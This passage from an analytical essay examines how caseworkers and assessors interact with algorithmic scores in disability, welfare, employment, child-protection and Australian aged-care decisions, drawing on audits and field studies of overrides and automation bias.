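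A flagged file reaches an experienced adjudicator within one working day. The adjudicator applies the same medical standard as in any other case, and can refuse. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, counted 148,102 flagged cases in fiscal year 2020, or 7.1 percent of the total. Half of these had a decision within 13 days, compared with 100 days for the other cases, although about a quarter of the flagged cases took more than a month.

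The Social Security Administration (SSA) still uses the model and continues to refine it, according to its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. A place on the fast track is probably worth more now than it was in 2020. The SSA's *FY27 President's Budget Overview* puts the average wait for an initial disability decision at 226 days in fiscal year 2025 and projects 140 days for 2027. The agency says it processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). If the model flagged the same share as in 2020, roughly 160,000 of those cases would have been fast-tracked, but the two years' totals may not count the same things.

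The best evidence that the flag finds very sick people is their death rate. Among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1 percent of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. These figures are less informative about whom the model missed. Unflagged adult cases outnumbered flagged ones by almost 17 to one that year, so even without the refused applicants, the 4.5 percent represents many dying people in a queue with a median wait of 86 days.

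The Inspector General's audit found that for several years, equal scores did not always lead to equal treatment. The SSA had given each state office its own threshold, based partly on how many fast-track files the office could handle. In May 2010, 12,638 files had scores high enough to qualify somewhere in the country, but 3,692 of them went into the ordinary queue because the offices that received them had higher thresholds. By September 2011 the agency had moved most offices to a standard threshold, but 1,046 files above it still missed the fast track during the changeover. Since December 2011, each of four types of claim has had a single nationwide threshold.

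The old practice had some justification. The cut-off in Okati and colleagues' proof also rises where people have less time, so an office with few experienced adjudicators should take fewer fast-track files. But a practice that is efficient within each office can be unfair to applicants across offices, and an applicant in a busy state would not have known that her score was good enough elsewhere. The auditors supported the national thresholds. They examined how the agency used the scores but not the model itself, so their findings do not establish how good the scores were.

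Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 40,000 people, went further and let software issue decisions on social assistance, the cash benefit for people with no other means of support. It introduced the program in 2017 as a digital co-worker named Ernst, and was the first municipality in the country to fully automate decisions in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020). The program uses robotic process automation, in which scripts operate ordinary office programs much as a clerk would. In a 2018 presentation, Trelleborg Municipality divided the work into gathering information, calculating, deciding and paying, with a separate step for expenses above the standard amount, and promised applicants a decision the next day.

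Most of this is arithmetic on income and household data, so it is probably better suited to automation than a judgment about someone's health. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation cites the town's own report that handling time fell from ten days to one. That is a real benefit for someone without money for food, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions were accurate.

How a program like this handles claims it cannot approve matters more than how fast it works. It can pass them to a social worker, who then takes responsibility for any refusal. If it sends out refusals itself, the applicant may be the first person to check the result. AlgorithmWatch notes that Swedish law gave these decisions to municipal committees, which could delegate them to an employee. It remained unclear whether they could also delegate them to software, even if it was called a co-worker.

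### Arrangements in which a person can change the result

More commonly, software advises and a person decides. According to surveys cited in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024), around 10 percent of Swedish municipalities use robotic process automation in social assistance. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes a version in which the program takes over part of the investigation and proposes a decision, which social workers may then review. Austria's employment service had planned something similar.

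When software only advises and a person must look at every file, the agency saves time only if that person spends less effort on each one, which usually means relying on the software's proposal. A manager who plans for large savings is therefore counting on light review, whatever guidance staff receive. Advice can also make the work harder. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier research on decision aids in child welfare, which found that having to reconcile their own clinical assessment with the program's left caseworkers with more uncertainty and made their decisions less reliable.

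Some agencies, for good reasons, let a caseworker depart from the software's result only with a supervisor's approval. The Boston housing staff who stretched the emergency exception for favored applicants would have found that harder if someone had to sign off on each case. Managers can also use a record of departures to see where the software keeps going wrong, and the supervisor may catch a caseworker's own mistake. Inexperienced staff can benefit most because, as Saxena and colleagues describe it, professional expertise includes knowing when to ask for supervision.

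However, the supervisor has usually not met the applicant and reads only what the caseworker wrote. Caseworkers also have to justify departing from the program's result but not agreeing with it, so a wrong result that a caseworker accepts goes unnoticed, while a correct departure makes work for two people. An agency could reduce this imbalance by having supervisors also check a random sample of agreements. If it most wants to avoid wrongful refusals, it could require approval only for departures that reduce support.

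Escalation means passing a doubtful result to someone else who may change it. It gives a caseworker less power than an override, because the result can change only if someone reviews the case. Until then, the program's result may determine how much support the applicant receives.

### Arrangements in which a person cannot

A person can do most of the work without deciding the result. In Australian aged care, the assessor gathers the facts and the software turns them into a classification level. This division makes some sense because software cannot watch an applicant get out of a chair. A skilled assessor who gets the applicant to talk honestly about showering will also reduce the software's error more than most improvements to the code.

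But the assessor can correct only factual errors. If every answer is accurate and the rules still give Joan too little support, perhaps because two moderate problems together are far worse than either alone, the assessor has no legitimate way to fix it. The assessor could still get her the right level of support by recording a false answer. If an agency doesn't let assessors openly depart from the rules, they may do this instead, which would make the agency's data less accurate.

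In another arrangement, a person signs a result that the rules do not let them change. The official may notice that the file belongs to a different applicant, or that someone typed 8 where the answer was 3, and send it back. The signature also gives Joan a name to put on her appeal. But it does not provide a check on the calculation. An official who has to issue whatever the program computes has the same error rate as the machine on correctly entered files, so the difference m(x) − h(x) is zero for every such file, regardless of the official's experience or training. The signature can even do harm if it leads a reader to believe that someone weighed the matter.

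Agencies also combine these arrangements. A program may approve small grants automatically, advise on medium ones and set the amount of large ones by formula. The claim that "a human is always involved" could be true of all three.

### From the counter to the design office

In 2002, the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described three stages in how discretion changes as software takes over decisions of this kind. In a street-level bureaucracy, the kind Lipsky studied, officials meet clients and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through forms and programs that lead them to a result. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program handles cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer questions from the public. Their examples included Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

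Their central point was that discretion moves to different people. Someone still has to decide what counts as income, or whether a person who sleeps on a friend's sofa is homeless, but now a designer, a lawyer or an analyst decides it once for everybody. For example, a single research office at the SSA set the QDD thresholds for more than a hundred offices around the country. The agency also had a target for the share of cases to flag, which rose from 3.8 percent in fiscal year 2009 to 6.5 percent in 2015. No adjudicator chose that target, which affected how long thousands of sick people waited.

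Moving discretion from caseworkers to software designers has some advantages. A designer does not know the applicants and so cannot favor a neighbor. People can also debate a written rule before it hurts anyone, which they cannot do with a caseworker's habit. Bovens and Zouridis thought automation could make the application of the law almost perfect, and worried mainly about hard cases and who controls the designers.

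Their account fits student grants better than home care. Nearly everything that matters for a student grant is already in a database, but for home care someone has to visit Joan and choose which box describes her. Saxena and colleagues spent eight months at an American child welfare agency and found that caseworkers used four different algorithms in their daily work but kept some discretion. They concluded that such tools can support discretion if the agency's procedures support the tools, but can damage it if the agency relies on them too heavily.

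### Four tests of authority

Working through a case is a better way to find out who has the last word than reading an organization chart, which rarely settles it. Suppose the software puts Joan in level 3 and the assessor is certain that she needs level 5. Who can give her level 5 this week? If a caseworker or supervisor can, the agency has kept some decision authority with its staff. If she has to appeal, nobody inside the process has that authority. The same question applies to lowering her level, since some staff may reduce support but not increase it.

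It also matters how much extra work it takes to override the program. Suppose a caseworker has 24 files and six hours to read them. Confirming the program's result takes her 10 minutes, but overriding it takes 55 because she has to write a justification and find a supervisor. Confirming all 24 would leave her two hours, enough time to override two of the results instead. If the program is wrong on a quarter of her files, as it was for the complex ones in the earlier example, she would need to override six. Even if she has full authority on paper and spots every error, four people will still get the wrong result that day.

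The reviewer also needs information that the program did not have. SSA adjudicators read medical evidence that the model was not given, so they can catch its mistakes. A reviewer who gets only the score and the answers behind it can do little more than repeat the calculation. Publishing the code does not replace an explanation of the individual case. AlgorithmWatch reported that an analysis of Trelleborg's source code had brought little transparency, and that the personal data of hundreds of people had wrongly become public.

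Finally, someone has to be able to change the program's rules. A caseworker who overrides the same mistake every week helps the applicants she sees, but the program will repeat it for everyone else until someone with access to the rules corrects it. That person may work for a supplier whose contract charges for changes, or in a ministry that revises the rules once a year. An agency should be able to name who can change a threshold and say when a caseworker's report last led them to do so.

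## What do caseworkers do with the scores they are given?

The error counts in the previous section rest on the assumption that people catch a program's mistakes at some fixed rate. In practice, some caseworkers follow a score, some ignore it, and some respond to it in ways its designers did not intend. The best evidence comes from employment offices, where people apply for help, and from hotlines that take reports of child neglect.

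### A field experiment in Switzerland

The employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg wanted to find newly unemployed people who were likely to stay out of work for a long time, so that caseworkers could help them early. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyzes an experiment there with 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. The job seekers registered between October 2013 and February 2014.

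At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded her impressions of the client's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and estimated how many days the client would take to find work. A statistical model combined her answers with administrative records to make its own forecast. The program then showed each caseworker the model's forecast, on a colored "barometer", for a random half of her clients. Every caseworker had clients in both halves, so differences between strict and lenient caseworkers cannot explain the results.

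Caseworkers spent more effort on people with short forecasts, though the service had hoped they would spend more on people with long ones. When the model predicted 90 days or fewer, seeing the forecast raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. For longer forecasts it made no detectable difference. The extra meetings also departed from official guidelines, which said that people with good prospects needed a meeting only every two months. Caseworkers did not noticeably change how often they imposed sanctions, assigned training programs or required job applications.

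The extra attention seems to have helped the people who got it, but the people the scheme was meant for did not benefit. Among those with short forecasts, job seekers whose caseworker had seen the forecast were about 7 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment for a job within three months. After twelve months the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the meetings may mostly have brought forward jobs that these people would have found anyway. They showed no sign of taking worse-paid jobs or returning to the service sooner.

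The pattern appeared only when caseworkers saw the program's forecast. In the other half of the experiment, where they saw no forecast, they did not hold more meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that caseworkers prefer easy clients.

Arni and Körtner suspect that caseworkers were protecting themselves. Swiss supervisors follow a performance index in which a quick return to work counts for half, and many discuss it with their staff. Without a forecast, a caseworker can explain a client's long unemployment by saying the case was difficult. That explanation is less convincing if the file contains a forecast of 60 days and the client is still unemployed after 150.

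Their model expresses this with a benchmark. Suppose that the supervisor tolerates a spell of κp days, where p is the forecast and κ stands for how lenient the supervisor is. The caseworker, having seen the forecast, expects a spell of b days, and effort e shortens it by that proportion. The least effort that meets the benchmark is then

e = 1 − κp / b

With κ at 1 and a forecast of 60 days, a caseworker who expects a spell of 80 days must shorten it by a quarter to meet the benchmark, which she may think she can do. If the forecast were 90 days, she would not need to shorten it at all. But if the forecast is 60 days and she expects 240, she must shorten the spell by three quarters, and she may conclude that she will miss the benchmark whatever she does and so has little reason to try. The data fit this account fairly well, since the increase in meetings was largest, at around 13 points,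 where the caseworker expected a short spell and the model predicted one.

But the experiment did not measure fear of blame, and the model assumes that supervisors look at the forecasts. A caseworker might also have read a good forecast as a sign that one more meeting would be enough to get the person into work. Arni and Körtner had no data on which clients the caseworkers thought would benefit most from help, so they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

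The forecasts were also poor, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3 percent. Caseworkers therefore rearranged their time around a number less informative than their own judgment. They also found the tool's questionnaire cumbersome, and most refused to fill it in until supervisors made it nearly compulsory. Caseworkers would presumably have trusted a better model more, but if the fear-of-blame account is right, they still would not have given the extra meetings to the people at risk.

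### Swedish and Polish employment offices

The Swedish employment service shows its caseworkers a recommendation but not the score behind it. Its program uses 26 facts, several of them about the job seeker's neighborhood, to recommend either searching independently or joining a support program such as coaching or training. *Prediction versus Discretion*, an unpublished paper (Rambjer, 2025), examined 130,705 of these decisions, which 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. Job seekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so caseworkers see similar mixes of people and their results can be compared.

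Caseworkers departed from 13.5 percent of recommendations overall, but from 53.7 percent of those for a support program and 9.3 percent of those to search independently. Most departures still added people to programs, because only about 12,000 recommendations were for a program. Roughly 11,000 departures put people into a program, and 6,500 had them search independently instead. Some departures were not considered judgments, because the records often lacked an explicit decision. In those cases, Rambjer generally counted people as searching independently if they had not started a program within three months.

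To judge the departures, a researcher needs to know how people in a program would have done without it, which no record shows. Rambjer estimated this by using the fact that some caseworkers send far fewer people to programs than others, and tested whether the people left to search alone were those who could manage alone. When caseworkers and the software left the same share of people to search alone, the share of those people who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower for the caseworkers' choices than for the software's. Only about 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the software. Caseworkers are half a point above random assignment in the paper's table but half a point below it in the text, so it is less clear how they compare with chance.

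According to the employment service's own figures, the program classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. The service replaced it in April 2023 because it performed poorly. Most caseworkers still classified fewer outcomes correctly than the program did, which is a problem for anyone who expects human review to improve a weak tool.

Caseworkers may have been pursuing a different goal, such as giving places to the people who would gain most from them. If they had done this well, total employment should have risen as they departed from the recommendations more often, but it fell. Compared with following every recommendation, the average rate of departure was associated with 1.4 percentage points less full-time employment after six months and about 3 percent lower earnings. After twelve months, the employment difference was no longer distinguishable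 from zero, but earnings were still lower. Training can take more than a year to improve employment or earnings, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the caseworkers.

When caseworkers departed from the program's recommendations, they also changed who got help. The program recommended support for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives, while caseworkers assigned it to 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives. Even after allowing for the groups' different job prospects, Rambjer found that the program favored immigrants and that caseworkers reduced the imbalance, mainly by giving natives more places. Natives do not seem to have benefited, at least in the short run. More departures were associated with lower employment among natives and no detectable change among immigrants.

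Officers in Poland's job centers rarely changed the software's results. From 2014, the centers used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the services they could get. The third profile, for people furthest from work, gave access to very little. Officers could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. In 2018, the country's Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on the data used for profiling belonged in a statute rather than a minister's regulation. The government ended the scheme in 2019.

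### Child-protection hotlines

The most detailed data on how workers treat scores come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated how likely a child was to be reported again or placed in foster care. If a report involved several children, staff saw only the highest score.

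An investigation can lead to help for a family that never applied for it, but it is also an intrusion, and some families lose their children as a result. A benefits officer who disregards a low score might give someone extra support, while a hotline worker who does so sends an investigator to a family's home. Hotline findings about which kind of mistake is worse therefore do not apply to home care or housing, but findings about how workers weigh a score against what they have read and heard, and what they do when the score is wrong, still apply.

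A technical fault made it possible to study this. For more than two years, the tool misread some records, often counting past events as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have produced. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that staff were legally required to investigate.

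Workers responded to the tool by choosing different reports to investigate. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it arrived, probably because the county already investigated as many as it had staff for. Among reports that scored high enough for a flag, though, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. A larger share of investigations also ended with help for the family. The proportion of investigated reports that led to a new case or joined an open one rose from 37 to 44 percent.

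Staff did not always follow the tool. When the foster-care score reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. Even so, staff investigated only 66 percent of flagged reports, and 57 percent of those flagged because of the fault.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They investigated reports that should have had a mandatory flag about equally often however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Except in the top band, they treated reports whose scores were too high much like reports with correct scores.

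These results are more reassuring about missed cases than about false alarms. More than half the families with a mistaken flag were still investigated. Some of them may have needed it, since "mistaken" here means only that the tool had processed its data incorrectly, and a correct score of 17 would still be high. But if benefits staff behave the same way, they will be more likely to help an applicant whom the software missed than to clear one whom it wrongly flagged for fraud.

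In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined how workers affected the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. They used two years of records from the same hotline, up to July 2018, and observed and interviewed staff. If the tool had decided alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they weighed the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

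The 20-point gap describes a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone, which the county says it never does. A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions are better, because if one group of children faced more danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. The tool predicted its target outcomes better than workers did, but Cheng and colleagues found that workers were trying to achieve something else. A county-commissioned evaluation found greater accuracy for children whose cases staff investigated, and possibly slightly less for those whose cases they closed.

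A randomized trial is better evidence than a comparison of records, because the researchers assign the tool to workers or cases at random. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran one in child protection. Arni and Körtner and Rambjer both cite it as a case in which giving workers algorithmic information improved outcomes. Together with the Allegheny results, the trial is reasonable evidence that a score can help workers, at least when they also have a detailed report.

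### What an override rate can show

Agencies often cite overrides as evidence that staff remain in charge. The rates in these studies vary enormously.

| Result that the software produced | Share that workers departed from |
|---|---|
| Polish profile | Under 1% |
| Swedish recommendation to search alone | 9.3% |
| Swedish recommendation for a support program | 53.7% |
| Allegheny "mandatory" flag | 34% |
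| Allegheny "mandatory" flag caused by the fault | 43% |

The effort required to reject a result does not explain why workers rejected some results more often than others. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, and Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason when they turned down a recommendation for coaching, yet these were the results that workers rejected most often. The requirements may still have prevented some rejections.

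Polish officers changed fewer than 1 percent of the profiles, and they probably left many mistakes in place. If 10 percent of the profiles were wrong, officers corrected at most a tenth of the errors. A rate below 1 percent would be about right if only half a percent were wrong, but it would be surprising if a short questionnaire could assess something as uncertain as a person's job prospects that accurately. The rate does not explain why officers changed so few profiles. They may have trusted them, lacked the time to question them or expected trouble from a supervisor.

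A higher override rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no results, of which 100 are wrong, and each reverses 100 results, an override rate of 10 percent. In the first office, 70 of the reversals correct an error and 30 create one, which leaves 60 errors. In the second, staff reverse results more or less at random, so they correct 10 errors and create 90. That leaves 180 errors, nearly twice as many as if they had accepted every result.

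The rate also doesn't capture changes in behavior that involve no override. In Fribourg the program recommended nothing, so caseworkers had nothing to reverse, but the forecasts still changed whom they met. By contrast, Rambjer describes an earlier randomized trial in which caseworkers could see a program's recommendations but mostly did not act on them, and employment was no different from the comparison group's.

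### Why caseworkers follow a score or ignore it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's result despite evidence against it. It can lead a worker to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or to act on a wrong flag. Much of the research comes from aircraft cockpits, where pilots sometimes rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues note in their review that complex tasks and time pressure may worsen the bias, while people who expect to answer for their decisions are less prone to it.

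People can also be too skeptical and stop using a program after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Studies of automation bias have mostly used tasks with an answer that someone could check, such as a diagnosis, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasts of what people will do. Social support involves both kinds of task. An assessor can check whether Joan can shower alone, but nobody yet knows whether a job seeker will find work by spring. If the laboratory pattern holds, staff will question a calculated level of care less readily than a forecast, but the field studies have not tested this.

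Some workers may use a score only when it supports what they already think, a habit researchers call *selective adherence*. The Fribourg results are weak evidence of this. Caseworkers reacted most when the forecast matched their own expectation, but a short forecast and a short expectation each went with more meetings, and the combination added almost nothing beyond the sum of the two. That estimate is imprecise.

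Selective adherence is more harmful when it depends on who the client is. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the default for moderate-risk defendants was release without financial bail. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities grew. Allegheny's workers, by contrast, reduced racial disparities. An agency therefore needs to measure what its own staff do to know whether human involvement makes its results more or less fair.

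Caseworkers seem to pay the most attention to extreme scores. In Allegheny, decisions matched the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, particularly when scores were very high or very low. The mandatory flag explains some of the change for high scores but none of it for low ones. A score of 2 or 19 is easy to interpret, but with a 12 the worker has to rely mainly on the call. Many applicants for support are near a boundary between two bands, where a score may influence the worker less than its designers expect.

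Workload probably affects how caseworkers use scores, but the field studies offer little direct evidence. Allegheny's screeners spend 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call, including the report to the supervisor, and the researchers could not cut that to five minutes to test the effect. In the simulated welfare office described in the previous section, reviewers who saw the recommendation first corrected fewer errors and came closer to simply approving it. Those reviewers were language-model agents that did not get tired or have a supervisor to fear, so the result cannot show how workload or blame would affect a person.

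The effect of blame on a caseworker can depend on whether the software produces a forecast or a recommendation. Arni and Körtner contrast their forecasts with the recommendations that Kentucky's judges received. A judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant has some protection from blame if the defendant reoffends. A forecast that a case will be easy gives a caseworker no such protection, and she can no longer excuse a bad outcome by saying the case looked hard. An agency that wants staff to question its software should therefore look at what happens to those who follow it and turn out to be wrong, as well as to those who depart from it.

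Caseworkers can also use a score to support a decision they have already made. The Danish caseworkers whom Flügge and colleagues brought together thought that AI could help them argue to management that a client needed extra resources, and justify a placement to the client. This can help an applicant whose needs managers would otherwise dismiss, but a score used this way provides no check on the caseworker's judgment.

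### When review corrects errors

Swedish caseworkers' reasons for overriding the program give the clearest indication of when human judgment helps. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a coaching recommendation and let someone search for work alone. Rambjer compared these people's later employment with an estimated average of 55.6 percent for all job seekers.

| Reason for letting the person search alone | People | Employment compared with the average |
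|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Caseworker expects the person to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Person declined the program | 195 | 32.0 points lower |
| All departures of this kind | 6,607 | 1.1 points lower |

Taken together, caseworkers' departures from the scores were no better than random choices. But caseworkers were usually right when they knew that someone had a job lined up, because the software lacked that information. Their forecasts were also better than chance, but by much less. People who declined the program did badly on their own, which suggests that agreeing to their wishes was often a mistake if the only aim was employment. A caseworker may still have good reasons to respect a refusal. Some of the other departures applied eligibility rules, such as one that barred company board members from joining a program,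 so poor employment in that group does not count against the caseworkers' judgment.

The comparison is rough because people recommended for coaching had already been unemployed for at least six months and may have had worse prospects than the average job seeker. If so, the caseworkers' forecasts were better than they appear in the table.

Allegheny's workers had a similar advantage over the faulty tool. They had heard the call and could open the database, where the records the tool had misread were still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was an important reason workers caught so many scores that were too low. They also point out that the staff had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well.

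Cheng and Chouldechova studied 76 screeners and more than 28,000 reports from the same hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. Staff who had worked there before the tool was introduced investigated more reports at every score, and newer staff followed the scores more closely. But they found no evidence that the experienced staff were better at compensating for the fault. For this kind of error, having the right records seems to have mattered more than having worked without the software. The study did not measure whether either group made better decisions overall, so it does not show that an agency can safely let old skills disappear.

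Asking workers for their own view before they see the score may help, but it is not enough. Cheng and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners made a recommendation before running the tool, whereas Cheng and Chouldechova say the recommendation came after the score. In Fribourg, where the order is clear, caseworkers wrote down their own forecast first and still moved their effort to the wrong people. Recording a first opinion gives the agency something to compare with the score, but it does not change what supervisors reward.

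When caseworkers review a score, they are most likely to correct a missing or false fact that they can check. Their review is much less reliable when they have to guess how a stranger's life will go over the next six months or which course of action will help that person most. Reviewers who see only the answers used to calculate the score will rarely notice a false one.

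## What happens when assessors may not change the result?

Caseworkers in Fribourg, Sweden and Allegheny County could all act against the program when they thought it was wrong. Since 1 November 2025, assessors who visit older Australians have not been able to do so for the result that usually matters most, the person's level of ongoing home care. About 1.1 million people get aged care through Australia's home support system, according to Orange City Life, so even a small share of wrong results would affect thousands.

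### The interview and the two algorithms

The assessor interviews the applicant and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and social needs. It contains 11 validated instruments, short tests that researchers had already tried on other groups of people. The version that assessors used in a 2023 trial included scales for incontinence and depression, a mobility test, and tests of memory and thinking, one of them for Indigenous Australians. Assessors use many of these only when a person meets certain criteria. If Joan says nothing that suggests low mood, the assessor may not use the depression scale, and the software will have no depression score.

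One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, or finds that the person does not qualify for ongoing home support. The eight levels of the Support at Home program range from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an expert critique from April 2026. An error of one level changes a person's funding by about $5,300 to $20,000 a year, depending on the level.

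A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue, so someone can get the right level and still wait too long for it. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and extensive needs, but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates why priority matters as much as funding for someone whose condition is getting worse. The assessment may be out of date by the time her care starts.

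The funding algorithm has three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well she already gets the help she needs. Suppose Joan and a neighbor have equally bad arthritis, but the neighbor's daughter lives with him and helps him shower. That difference would count in the second layer. The third layer covers "compounding factors", which make life more complicated for one person than for another with similar abilities and help.

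This third layer should catch some cases in which two moderate problems are worse together than either is alone. It consists of regression equations that give each factor a weight, as the Austrian employment model does. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the equations, as an official acknowledged in an internal email on 19 October 2025. A lawyer or an adviser with a copy of the rules could therefore follow only part of the calculation.

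A delegate then signs two decisions, one on which services the person may receive and one on the classification level. The rules do not allow the delegate to choose an ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produced.

### How the override shrank

In a notice scheduled for 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department described the restriction to assessment staff as a clarification of when they could override the result. It said that under the updated manual they could still do so to recommend short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care. They could also recommend residential care, provided they were not also recommending ongoing home support. They were not to use the override to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of home support.

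An assessor who thinks level 3 is too little for Joan may override the software to recommend a nursing home, but not to give her one more level of care in her own home. Joan would have to want residential care, and most people assessed for home care presumably don't. Even so, the rule is odd, because it gives assessors more freedom to recommend residential care than extra home care in a program meant to help people stay at home.

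Officials also prepared a telephone script for calls to the organizations that employ assessors, with answers to likely questions. One question was premised on the department removing assessors' ability to exercise clinical judgment. The prepared answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgment when completing the questionnaire. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. They could not, but they could choose culturally appropriate instruments during the interview.

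The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted exceptions. Anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with assessment organizations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. An assessor could therefore cause trouble for her employer by changing Joan's level without authority, but not by accepting a level she thought was wrong.

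Mistakes in the form are handled separately. A delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision, and the applicant or her registered supporter can ask the department for a review within 28 days of receiving the notice. If someone wrongly entered that Joan can shower alone, either request might fix it.

On 19 and 20 October, less than two weeks before the start, officials were still exchanging example scenarios for the guidance, and one warned that a draft raised a problem of legal authority. The department blacked out much of this exchange, including the legal advice, so the options officials considered remain unknown. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that other released emails show the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the start that assessors would have no power to override.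 The petition is a campaigner's account and not strong evidence for this.

### What the trial could show

The department has repeatedly cited its 2023 trial to defend the algorithm. In April that year it began a three-month pilot of the questionnaire, which produced 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, an analytics consultancy, whether the data were fit for purpose.

Taylor Fry examined whether the data were complete, valid and reliable, and whether they overrepresented people with higher or lower needs than average. It did not review the model that the department was building from them. Its opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would work alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25 and would not determine funding directly. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without financial consequences before relying on it. The firm's scope did not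 include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and the department's option of keeping one was an important consideration in its opinion. The firm also urged the department not to rely on its review alone.

The trial therefore cannot support the later ban on overrides, and Taylor Fry was explicit about that limit. At the time, the department expected to test the model substantially before deciding how much responsibility people should keep. Some errors are acceptable in a system that only advises people but would be unacceptable if its results were binding, because people can correct some of the errors in advice.

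The trial also collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3 percent of participants completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria for using them. That is fewer than 660 people for each instrument, or an average of about 80 for each of the eight levels that the program later adopted. Few assessors used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. These gaps are a reason to check the eventual weights most carefully for people with uncommon combinations of problems, although they do not show that the weights are wrong.

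The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Aged Care Guide reports that, at a Senate hearing, it emerged that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout and had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. Both sides' statements about trials can be true, because assessors had tried out the questions on thousands of people but nobody had tried out the final algorithm in its current role.

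Even 200,000 assessments could fail to show whether the algorithm's awards meet people's needs. According to the April critique, a better method would be to assess a large number of people, record the care they need, and then check whether those who got it did well. The critique found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. A model built on those estimates can at best reproduce the experts' opinion, including any tendency to underrate certain needs. The critique also warned that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, particularly to people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs, but it gave no figure for the difference.

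### The case for a binding result

The department mainly argues for consistency. Its officials told assessment organizations that people with similar characteristics and needs would get the same funding. This is a serious argument, because if assessors could change levels freely, an applicant with a confident daughter and a sympathetic assessor might get a higher level than a frailer one who lived alone and didn't like to complain. The department also argues that aged-care money is limited and that a standard method distributes it fairly. It points out that assessors shape the result, because the algorithm uses only what they enter.

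The last point is weaker than it sounds, because an assessor who notices something the form doesn't cover cannot use it to change Joan's level. The argument from consistency is limited in a similar way, since "similar characteristics" means similar answers on the form. Two people who give similar answers but differ in some other important way will get the same level, and this will count as a success.

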